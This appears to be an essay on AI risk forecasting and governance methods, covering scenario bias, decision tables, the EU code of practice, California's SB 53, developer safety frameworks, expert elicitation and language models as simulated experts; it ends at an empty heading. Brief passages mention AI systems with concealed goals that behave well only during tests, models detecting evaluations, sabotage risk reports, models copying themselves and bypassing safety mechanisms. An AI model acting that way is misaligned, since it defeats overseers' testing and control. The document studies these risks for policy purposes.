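No participant saw both versions of an event, so none knowingly contradicted themselves. The invasion may have reminded people of a cause they had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was the worse estimate. This defence is partly fair, but it means that a story can either correct an estimate or inflate it, and the person making the estimate can't tell which has happened.

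Something similar happens when people split an event into cases. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports experiments in which the judged probability of an event rose when the description listed the ways it could happen, and fell when it listed the alternatives. For instance, an official might put the chance of a major AI-aided attack next year at 10%. If she were asked separately for the chance that there will be such an attack and that the first one will mainly target a hospital, a bank, a power grid or something else, she might answer 5%, 4%, 3% and 4%. The first attack can have only one main target, so her answers should add up to 10%, but they add up to 16%.

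Experience doesn't prevent the effect. In a later experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people estimated the chances in an invented case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. Considering these possibilities might save a life if planners usually forget them, but it might waste a day of searching if they don't. Other researchers, however, found that listing typical cases made no difference and that listing unusual ones lowered the estimate, so a scenario about a bizarre attack might make attacks in general seem less likely.

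Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked political experts' forecasts for 20 years, tried to open the experts' minds with scenario exercises. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of that name, explains that open-minded "foxes" consistently forecast better than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, another review, reports that foxes also learned more from surprises, revising their beliefs by 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Yet the foxes were the ones the exercises misled. After imagining many possible futures, they found so many believable that their probabilities added up to well over 100%.

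This is awkward for organisations that use scenarios to broaden people's thinking, because the exercises can worsen the estimates of the people best suited to them. There is much less evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions. Researchers could test this directly by giving half of a group of officials scenarios and the other half the same facts as a plain list, then comparing how well each half's plans would work for events that neither had seen.

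Asking for counts instead of percentages helps people avoid the conjunction fallacy. Researchers asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of respondents gave a higher one. When the researchers instead asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made this error. A workshop could copy this by asking in how many of 100 possible futures AI-aided attacks become common, and then in how many of those a strong regulator is also in place.

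### Should a scenario come with a probability?

The AI 2027 team publishes probabilities, while the UK government assigned none to its scenarios. Critics of probabilities argue first that nobody can estimate them well for advanced AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning, points out that AI experts disagree widely in surveys and give different answers when the wording changes. In one tournament, experts and forecasters with excellent records spent months debating the risk of extinction from AI, but the two groups' estimates did not converge.

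Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did a little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about AI whose answers are now known. Their average Brier score was 0.207. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The objection is strong for distant or unprecedented events and weaker for near-term ones. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers in a US government programme gave probabilities for more than 500 world events, and researchers could score the forecasts and learn which methods worked. The 2025 part of *AI 2027* could be graded within a year. But nobody can learn in this way from a forecast of an irreversible catastrophe.

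Critics also argue that a number looks more reliable than it is. Titotal worried that casual readers would see the graphs behind *AI 2027*, assume that the forecast was rigorous, and base major life decisions on it. But people form an impression of how likely a story is even when it includes no numbers. The forecasters in Istanbul more than tripled their estimate after reading one extra clause. Publishing a probability at least gives critics a specific figure to correct.

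Planners who see only a ranking of scenarios may prepare for the most likely one and forget the rest. If they also see that the most likely scenario has an 11% chance, they have a good reason to keep considering the others.

From these premises, titotal concludes that people should favour plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty". *The practical value of flawed models* replies that in AI governance such plans may not exist, or may not be very good. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could work badly in both cases. Convergence Analysis concedes much of this. It expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, and accepts that planners will have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

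Supporters of probabilities begin with limited budgets. Suppose a government can afford one of two safeguards. An emergency response team would prevent £100 million of damage if AI advances quickly and none if it advances slowly. A training scheme would prevent £30 million of damage if AI advances slowly and none if it advances quickly. If p is the probability of fast progress, the response team prevents more damage on average when:

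100p > 30(1 − p), or p > 23%

Without some idea of p, the government cannot rank the two by the damage they would prevent. Supporters add that an official can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate p, because if she buys the training scheme she acts as if p were below 23%. *The practical value of flawed models* likewise calls doing nothing a bet like any other. This does not quite show that she needs a probability, since she might choose by another rule, such as avoiding the worst possible result. But if a regulator has promised to act once the chance of severe harm passes 1% a year, it can't work out from stories alone when to act, and it needs something like the quantified risk models built for cyberattacks.

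### Ranges, rankings and conditional probabilities

The government can choose between the two safeguards without knowing the exact probability of fast progress. If experts agree that it is between 35% and 65%, the government should choose the response team, and a more exact figure would not change that. If their range is 10% to 60%, it includes the break-even point of 23%, so more research might change the decision. The government can find out how precise an estimate it needs by calculating the break-even point first.

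People tend to make ranges too narrow. The speed-up that METR's report implied fell in the outermost 4% of the team's most aggressive forecast, so a 90% range from that forecast would not have included it. A government relying on such a range could protect itself by asking how far outside it the true value would have to fall to change its decision.

Ranking scenarios requires even less of experts, but the result depends on how someone has divided up the future. Suppose slow progress has a 40% chance, fast progress 35% and steady progress 25%. Slow progress ranks first. If the author splits slow progress into one story about data shortages and another about regulation, with 20% each, fast progress ranks first, even though nobody has changed their mind. A regulator also can't tell from a ranking whether the top scenario has a 90% chance or a 9% chance. Rankings work best for comparing scenarios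 with a similar amount of detail, or safeguards whose order stays the same under every probability the experts consider reasonable.

Conditional probabilities let experts assess what would follow from a scenario without saying how likely the scenario is. An expert might refuse to estimate the chance of a treaty between the US and China but be willing to say that, if they signed one, there would be a 20% chance of a secret AI project within five years. An estimate that better inspections would reduce that chance to 5% would still be useful to a negotiator. *AI 2040* makes conditional predictions of this kind, though it doesn't give a percentage for each.

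A conditional forecast should have a broad condition, because nobody can check the estimate if the condition is never met. "If the two countries sign a treaty" may well come true, but "if events follow all ten steps of this story" almost certainly won't. Forecasts that look unconditional can have the same problem. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if developers do not deliberately slow down, yet they are urging developers to slow down. If developers do so and no such system exists by the end of 2027, no one will know whether the forecast was right.

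## How governments and companies use the methods

Governments mostly use scenarios to test policies before adopting them, while AI developers mostly use them to decide which tests and safeguards a model needs. Both usually have to act before there is agreement on how likely each scenario is.

### Testing policies against scenarios

To stress-test several policies, an analyst lists them in the rows of a table, puts the scenarios in the columns, and estimates how each policy would turn out in each scenario. She then looks for a policy with tolerable results in every scenario. In this invented example, a government is deciding how strictly to regulate AI developers. The figures are losses in billions of pounds, including the damage from AI and the cost of the rules.

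| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Medium rules | 5 | 8 | 30 |
| Strict rules | 12 | 12 | 15 |

No policy is best in every scenario. If the government can tolerate a loss of up to £20 billion, only strict rules keep losses within that limit in all three scenarios. If it can tolerate £30 billion, medium rules do too. Because the choice of limit affects which policies are acceptable, the government should set it before anyone sees the results.

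Another approach is to minimise regret, which is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss any listed policy would have caused in the same scenario. If progress is fast, medium rules cost £30 billion and strict rules £15 billion, so medium rules have a regret of £15 billion.

| Policy | Regret if slow | Regret if steady | Regret if fast | Worst regret | Average loss if the chances are 60%, 30% and 10% |
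|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 2 | 45 | 45 | 10.2 |
| Medium rules | 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 8.4 |
| Strict rules | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 12.3 |

A government that wants to minimize its worst regret will choose strict rules. If it believes the probabilities in the last column and wants to minimize its average loss instead, it will choose medium rules. The choices differ because minimizing the worst regret doesn't account for how unlikely fast progress is.

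A rough probability is enough here too. If slow progress is twice as likely as steady progress, medium rules have the lowest average loss for any chance of fast progress between about 4% and 29%.

One weakness of minimising regret is that adding a policy the government would never adopt can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose someone adds a policy of subsidising developers, which would gain £4 billion if progress is slow but lose £15 billion if it is steady and £90 billion if it is fast. Its worst regret is £75 billion, so it would never be chosen. But with strict rules, the government would now miss a gain of £4 billion in the slow scenario as well as paying £12 billion. The worst regret of strict rules therefore rises to £16 billion, while that of medium rules stays at £15 billion, so the government switches to medium rules. The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Without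 the fast scenario, minimising regret in the original table would lead to light rules.

In the table, the government also chooses only once. It could instead start with medium rules and prepare strict ones to bring in if AI begins to do most AI research. Suppose the preparation costs £1 billion and reduces the loss from fast progress to £20 billion in total. The losses are then 6, 9 and 20. This plan has a smaller worst regret (5) and a lower average loss (8.3) than any of the original three policies. A stress test is often most useful for suggesting a better policy that was not in the table.

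### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed stress-testing into a method called robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described in a 2003 book. Analysts simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures and search the results for the conditions that make it fail. Those conditions become the scenarios. The analysts then change the plan and repeat the process.

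Suppose a ministry plans to start preparing new rules when AI-aided attacks reach 50 a month. The plan fails if attacks exceed 100 a month by the time the rules take effect. Attacks could grow by 0% to 40% a month, and preparation could take one to 12 months. Using whole numbers for both gives 492 possible futures, and the plan fails in the 286 where attacks more than double during preparation.

If preparation takes six months, the plan fails once growth reaches about 13% a month. The ministry can now ask experts the much narrower question of whether attacks could grow that fast for half a year. Cutting preparation to three months or starting it at 25 attacks a month instead of 50 would each let the plan cope with growth of up to about 25% a month, so the ministry can choose whichever is cheaper.

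The 286 failures do not mean that the plan has a 58% chance of failing, just as a count of configurations is not a probability. The method is attractive under deep uncertainty because people who disagree about the probabilities can still agree on which conditions make the plan fail. But they have to trust the simulation. Water managers in the Colorado River basin could draw on long records of river flow when they used robust decision making, whereas a ministry has no such record of AI-aided attacks.

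### The UK scenarios in use

The Government Office for Science encourages departments to use its 2026 scenarios as a common baseline and to write more specific versions for their own policy areas. It asks officials to consider what each scenario would mean for their area, how a policy would perform in it, and how the policy might need to change. The office also suggests using the scenarios for contingency plans, early warnings and tests against sudden shocks.

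Suppose a department wants the largest AI companies to let a UK regulator test their models before release. The middle column of this table comes from the office's scenarios, and the last column gives a problem that officials might identify.

| Scenario | Relevant feature | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Investment cuts have held back safety research | The regulator lacks good tests |
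| Open Frontier | Many companies compete, and downloadable models nearly match the best closed ones | The rule misses many capable models |
| Augmented Growth | Allies share safety standards, but checking compliance is hard | UK tests duplicate those of allies |
| Transformation Economy | AI is generally safe but displaces many workers | The rule does little about the main harm |
| Take-Off | The US controls access to the best systems, which have concealed goals | The regulator gets no access, or the systems behave well only during tests |

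The department could extend the rule to downloadable models and negotiate access with the US in advance. It could not tell from the scenarios how much to spend on each, because the office gave no likelihoods. The office argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. This claim seems too strong for a spending decision, since a rough range was enough to choose between the light, medium and strict rules.

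The UK government already estimates the likelihood of other threats. Touzet and colleagues describe its 2025 National Risk Register, which charts dangers from pandemics to cyberattacks in broad bands of likelihood and impact.

It is hard to tell whether the AI scenarios have changed any policy. The office reports that departments across government have used the 2023 set and that it is in regular demand, but its foreword and introduction do not name a policy that changed because of it. Departments could collect evidence of such changes with little effort by writing down a plan before each exercise and recording afterwards what they changed and why. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett similarly urged AI companies to set up procedures to make sure that risk assessments affect decisions.

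### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks that come with the most powerful capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a code of practice, describes one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online guide, says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

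A company that signs the code agrees to take these steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks, including four that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). The company decides how many to write and how detailed to make them.
3. Model each risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, building on the scenarios (Measure 3.3). Modelling here means specifying the pathways through which the risk could materialise.
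4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).
5. Decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable with a safety margin (Measure 4.1), and go ahead only if it is.

These are more demanding than a test of capabilities, but the code leaves the choice of modelling method open. Its glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. This standard is awkward to apply in practice. For example, METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the perspective of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU code, and stated that it did not believe the result was state of the art.

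Companies can also choose the format of their estimates. One company could submit a probability distribution from a Bayesian network, and another could submit a chart marked "unlikely" and "high impact". Both would have to use state-of-the-art methods, but a regulator would struggle to compare the two estimates. Companies must also define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may include risk estimates in the definition. A company could therefore model a risk in detail and still base its decision mainly on capability scores.

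The code recognises that risks can interact. It lists the potential to trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions among the features that contribute to making a risk systemic, and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. However, companies analyse each risk separately, and Measure 4.1 leaves it to them to explain how they judge the overall risk. Suppose a company accepts four risks because each has a 1% chance of happening in a year. The chance that at least one happens could be as low as 1%, if they always happen together, or as high as 4%, if no two ever happen in the same year. The 1% case could still be worse, because all four harms would happen at once. The company therefore cannot judge the overall risk without considering how the four are linked.

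Some of the paperwork could be useful to risk modellers. Signatories must estimate, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must also send the EU's AI Office the results of their risk modelling and describe the foreseeable conditions in which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. For instance, if a company wrote that its reasons depended on criminals being unable to remove a safeguard, officials would know to watch for ways of removing it. The public might see only a summary of this paperwork.

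### What California requires

California's SB 53 (2025) requires less analysis, but it is a law rather than a voluntary code. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They do not have to write scenarios, model pathways or estimate probabilities.

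The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". Forty separate cyberattacks costing $50 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold. The accumulation of smaller harms that Kasirzadeh describes would not count either. A cascade is harder to classify, because lawyers could argue over whether a blackout and the hospital deaths that follow are one incident or several.

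To meet the definition, a cyberattack must also involve a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Much of the misuse in SaferAI's cyber scenarios would probably not qualify, because human criminals direct the attacks.

From 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymised annual report on serious safety incidents. If these reports are detailed enough, they could gradually give risk modellers some of the failure history they lack.

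### What developers publish

Capability thresholds are prominent in these rules partly because companies were already using them. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI also says these frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

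The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which are far higher thresholds than California's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are "tracked" categories. OpenAI put less well understood dangers, such as a model copying itself without human help, in separate "research" categories while it developed threat models for them. Requiring a danger to be measurable is sensible for a company that has to test a model before release, but it would probably exclude most harms that build up slowly across society.

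OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is closer to the EU's approach. It describes structured processes for identifying systemic risks and for developing scenarios and threat models of how those risks could materialise.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. This is a cautious way to apply a threshold, because OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had the capabilities. The finding still concerns only capability, and doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

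Anthropic's published work covers how harm would happen in more detail. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes three stages in the company's threat modelling. Anthropic first maps actors, attack pathways and harms to judge whether a model is approaching a capability threshold. It then maps the ways an adversary could misuse the released model, and it also models threats to the model's security. The same report compared developers with the EU code's measures and found no published framework for some developers.

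Version 3.0 of Anthropic's AI safety policy added regular risk reports. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*, they come out every three to six months, cover capabilities, threat scenarios and safeguards, and need outside review in some circumstances. The article links the change to growing uncertainty about when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6.

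OpenAI and Anthropic both divide danger into categories or threat models, which makes it easier to assign experts and design tests but can leave no one responsible for studying the links between categories. Their frameworks do include some of these links. One of OpenAI's research categories covers models bypassing safety mechanisms, which would weaken the protection against every other danger. Anthropic's security work also matters for misuse, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. These are single connections, but a fuller assessment would estimate how much one failure raises the likelihood or severity of another. A reader can check a report for this by looking for places where a finding about one threat changes the estimate for another.

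### Using a risk model in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have long had to write safety cases. The writer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so that critics can see which part to dispute.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a similar structure. Its section on sabotage describes the threat, then argues through numbered claims. One claim is about what to expect from the latest model before examining it, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models for research. Another is about the results of alignment tests, including whether the model consistently pursues dangerous goals.

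A risk model can supply the evidence for a claim about likelihood. Take the earlier fault tree for a hospital that loses its patient records for weeks after an AI-aided attack. A developer might claim that the chance of this stays below 1% a year, and support the claim with three others:

- The fault tree includes every important route to the harm.
- Tests and incident records support its probabilities.
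- The probabilities combine to 0.84%, which is below the limit.

A critic could object, as before, that a shortage of money weakens staffing and backups together. If backups fail half the time when the staff miss an intrusion, instead of a quarter of the time, the total rises to 1.68% and the safety case fails. The developer could restore the case by showing that backups fail less than about 30% of the time in those circumstances. Both sides can see from the model that evidence on this failure rate would settle the argument.

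Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases should draw on risk models but cannot replace them. A safety case is not meant to cover every scenario or to estimate each one's likelihood and severity. The motives also differ, since a developer writing a safety case looks for reasons to believe its model is safe, while a good risk modeller looks for ways it could do harm. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers could build the risk models, independent experts could audit them, and regulators could compare the results with preset limits. That would go further than the EU code, which lets companies propose their own criteria, or SB 53, which sets no limit on the probability of harm.

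Developers can sometimes avoid risk modelling by showing that a model is too weak to help an attacker. If a model cannot find a flaw in a hospital's software, the number of criminals with access to the model hardly matters. OpenAI could no longer use that argument for cyberattacks once it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. A safety case for such a model has to show that safeguards will hold, that attackers will fail or that defenders will cope. Supporting those claims requires modelling how safeguards, attackers and defenders affect one another.

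## What data and judgement each method needs

A model of how attackers, safeguards and defenders affect one another needs estimates about all three. The table compares what people have to provide for each method. Where possible, the counts are for 15 factors with three states each, a typical size for a cross-impact study.

| Method | What people supply | Number of judgements | Output | How to check the result |
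|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological analysis | Pairs of states that cannot exist together | 945 pair checks | Possible configurations | Look for real cases of an "impossible" pair |
| Probabilistic cross-impact analysis | The probability of each state, and how each changes the others | At least 450 | A probability for each configuration | Compare forecasts with events |
| Cross-impact balances | A score for each influence | 1,890 scores | Configurations that support themselves | Vary the scores, and test them on past episodes |
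| Fault or event tree | A probability for each event | 5 in the hospital example | The chance of a particular harm | Compare each step with incident rates |
| Bayesian network | A probability for each combination of causes | 1,024 for one yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes | Probabilities that change with new evidence | Compare probabilities with observed frequencies |
| Causal map | Arrows and their signs | Up to 210 arrows | Feedback loops | Have a second group draw its own map |
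| Simulation | Starting values, rates and delays | At least one per stock, flow and delay | Changes over time | Match the results to past data |
| Role-play | Rules, players and a facilitator's rulings | No fixed number | Reactions that planners had missed | Replay with other players and rules |
| Storyline | A chain of events with causes | One choice per event | A detailed future | Grade the dated predictions |

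Fifteen factors form 105 pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of states, which gives 945 pairs of states to check for compatibility. A cross-impact matrix needs twice as many scores because experts score the influence in each direction. At one minute per judgement, the checks would take about 16 hours and the scores about 32. The scores would probably take longer, since it is harder to judge how strongly one state promotes another than whether the two are compatible.

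The count for a Bayesian network depends heavily on its arrows. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the formula for a single variable:

probabilities needed = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (s − 1)

Here s is the variable's number of states, and s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of states of its n causes. The last term is s − 1 because the final probability in each row follows from the others. For a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes, the formula gives 2¹⁰ × 1 = 1,024. A whole network of 15 three-state factors needs at most 242 probabilities if no factor has more than two direct causes, but up to 1,862 if each can have four. Deleting one doubtful arrow into a factor with four causes removes the need for 108 probabilities.

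Correlations between numerical estimates add to the work. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have ten possible correlations and ten have 45.

Even in well-studied fields, modellers fill many of these gaps with judgement. Drury and colleagues cite a review of environmental risk models in which 59 of 69 networks relied at least partly on experts, and 18 of those used no data to estimate their probabilities. In medicine, by contrast, researchers could estimate the probabilities in one heart disease network from about 205,000 health records, but nobody has a comparable set of records for AI-aided attacks.

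### Benchmarks, incident records and experts

Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts considered three sources of evidence for AI risk models: test results, records of past incidents and expert judgement. They found serious problems with each, and most of the remedies are slow.

Benchmarks show that a capability exists, but they don't measure how often people will use it to do harm. Participants also worried about models that detect when they are being tested, and about developers who report results selectively or in formats that can't be compared.

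Suitable benchmarks are hard to find even in cybersecurity, which has many benchmarks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Steve Barrett and colleagues examined 24 for SaferAI's cyber risk models and used two. Many of the others consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. Some of the scenarios depend on social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker), which neither of the two benchmarks covers, so the estimates for the social engineering steps are based on how well an AI system solves hacking problems. Workshop participants wanted tests designed for particular risk scenarios, and welcomed more realistic tests such as the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses.

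Incident records describe real harm but are incomplete. An entry may record an attack without the tools the attackers used, and databases of software flaws typically omit AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. If a database lists 50 AI-aided attacks one year and 100 the next, attacks may have doubled, or there may have been 500 in each year, of which investigators recognised 10% in the first and 20% in the second. Damage estimates also vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a risk model against past incidents.

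Measuring uplift also requires a baseline of attackers who work without AI, and they will become hard to find as AI spreads into ordinary criminal work. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to recruit people and give only some of them access to a model. Such a trial could measure how much a model helps a novice complete one step of an attack, but not how many novices would want to try.

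Jackson and colleagues see expert judgement as partly a way of compensating for weak tests. The workshop's participants thought that useful estimates require people who know both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and there are few of them. Barrett and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join their study, and nine accepted. Experts also need data to base their judgements on, so they cannot fully make up for poor tests and records. Forecasters with excellent track records on general questions might partly make up for the shortage of experts, but we don't yet know whether they can judge how much a particular AI capability helps with one technical step.

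### The MIT study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT study, surveyed 272 experts about one risk at a time, much as Kilian and colleagues asked about single states. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave catastrophic harm a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming no additional measures against AI risks.

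An official would want to know the chance that at least one of the 18 outcomes becomes a catastrophe. A footnote states that this joint probability "was not assessed" and that the outcomes are probably correlated. If each has exactly a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 10% if they always happen together and 85% if they are independent, and it could reach 100% if they overlap as little as possible.

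MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, gives the full definitions of the risks, some of which include interactions. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, and "multi-agent risks" include cascading failures. An expert could therefore count the same cyberattack twice, once under the race that led to it and once under cyberattacks. The researchers acknowledge that some risks overlap or interact, and that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon would fit two of their categories.

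The study's figures could supply starting probabilities for a model of risk interactions, but not the links between risks. A follow-up on those links could be short, because the five risks that experts rated most severe form only ten pairs, or 20 influences if direction matters.

### How elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning experts' judgements into estimates. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts first answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator then sends them all an anonymous summary, and they can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. The MIT study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi method to AI companies but only encourage cross-impact analysis.

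Other procedures include more discussion. Barrett and colleagues used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which experts estimate alone, meet to compare reasons, and then estimate again in private. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. One ransomware model had ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to supply 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, per round. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts estimate only after a discussion in which a facilitator encourages them towards consensus.

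These methods take a long time. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026). A risk assessment of five US nuclear power plants, published in 1990, took several years and involved several hundred experts.

Experts can agree on inaccurate estimates, even after all this work. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can check this directly for AI catastrophes. A common substitute is to ask experts related questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but someone who knows a lot about past ransomware may still be wrong about future AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried about AI.

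The ransomware study provides a partial test. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain of it, so Barrett and colleagues measured how closely the width of each expert's range followed the distance of their estimate from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8. One expert also estimated a quantity at a third of its level without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

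Someone then has to combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a harm at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%. The median is 3% and the mean is 10.2%, so a regulator with a limit of 5% would accept the risk using the median and reject it using the mean. The median doesn't reflect how extreme the fifth expert's estimate is, which is sensible if that expert misread the question but dangerous if he knows something the others don't, so the regulator should read his reasons before choosing.

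The order of the arithmetic also matters when combining experts' estimates. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps in an attack a 10% chance of success and another gives each step 50%. Averaging the experts first gives 30% for each step and 9% for the whole attack. Multiplying each expert's estimates first gives 1% and 25%, which average to 13%. Multiplying first is better here because it keeps each expert's view of the attacker intact.

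### Language models as experts

One way to fill in 1,890 scores is to use a language model. Ross and Ross had a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts chose the 15 factors themselves and scored every influence. Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly. The simulated experts also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5, which determined how widely the later simulation varied it. A score of 1 with the lowest confidence would come out negative roughly a quarter of the time, turning a weak push into a weak obstacle. Human panels could usefully record their confidence in each score too.

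The full transcripts, including those from later workshops with other simulated participants, run to more than 250,000 words and would take about 17 hours to read. But a critic can look up the stated reason for any score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. Ross and Ross say the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. But they report no comparison with a human panel, so readers can follow the simulated experts' arguments but can't tell from the transcripts whether the scores were good.

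Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more directly. They took published results from three hacking benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate at a time, and asked simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, simulated the experts, their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when they hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the models were evidently using what they already knew about those systems and benchmarks. This is a good result, but predicting a test score is much easier than predicting how often criminals will attack.

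To compare models with people, Lorenz and Fritz repeated earlier studies. In one of these, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), security experts estimated the chance of creating working malware with AI of a given ability. The study's two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of those panels by 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Because the two panels disagreed so much, a model's closeness to one of them is weak evidence of its accuracy.

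Simulated experts do worse on open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers. In the ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 put this number well below the human estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated that study with Claude Opus 4.1, its estimates for highly capable AI were higher than the human ones. The direction of the error depends on the model, so an analyst cannot correct simulated estimates by a fixed amount. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models rated cybersecurity risks lower on average than senior and specialist human experts did.

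Giving one model several personas adds less variety than using several models. In the repeated ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five experts played by one model should therefore count as little more than one opinion. These results suggest that the "council" of different models that Ross and Ross mention as an alternative would be a better design.

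The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by how much the first-round answers vary and how much different models disagree, because discussion narrows the final range without necessarily improving it.

The best argument for simulated panels may be that analysts can easily run them again, whereas correcting a question for a human panel could mean bringing busy experts back for another round. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim does pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning and reworded the question. GPT-5.1's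 answers then came within 6% of the human median.

Simulated estimates can also supplement data. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) found that starting with a language model's probabilities and updating them with data gave better results than using data alone.

### The circularity objection

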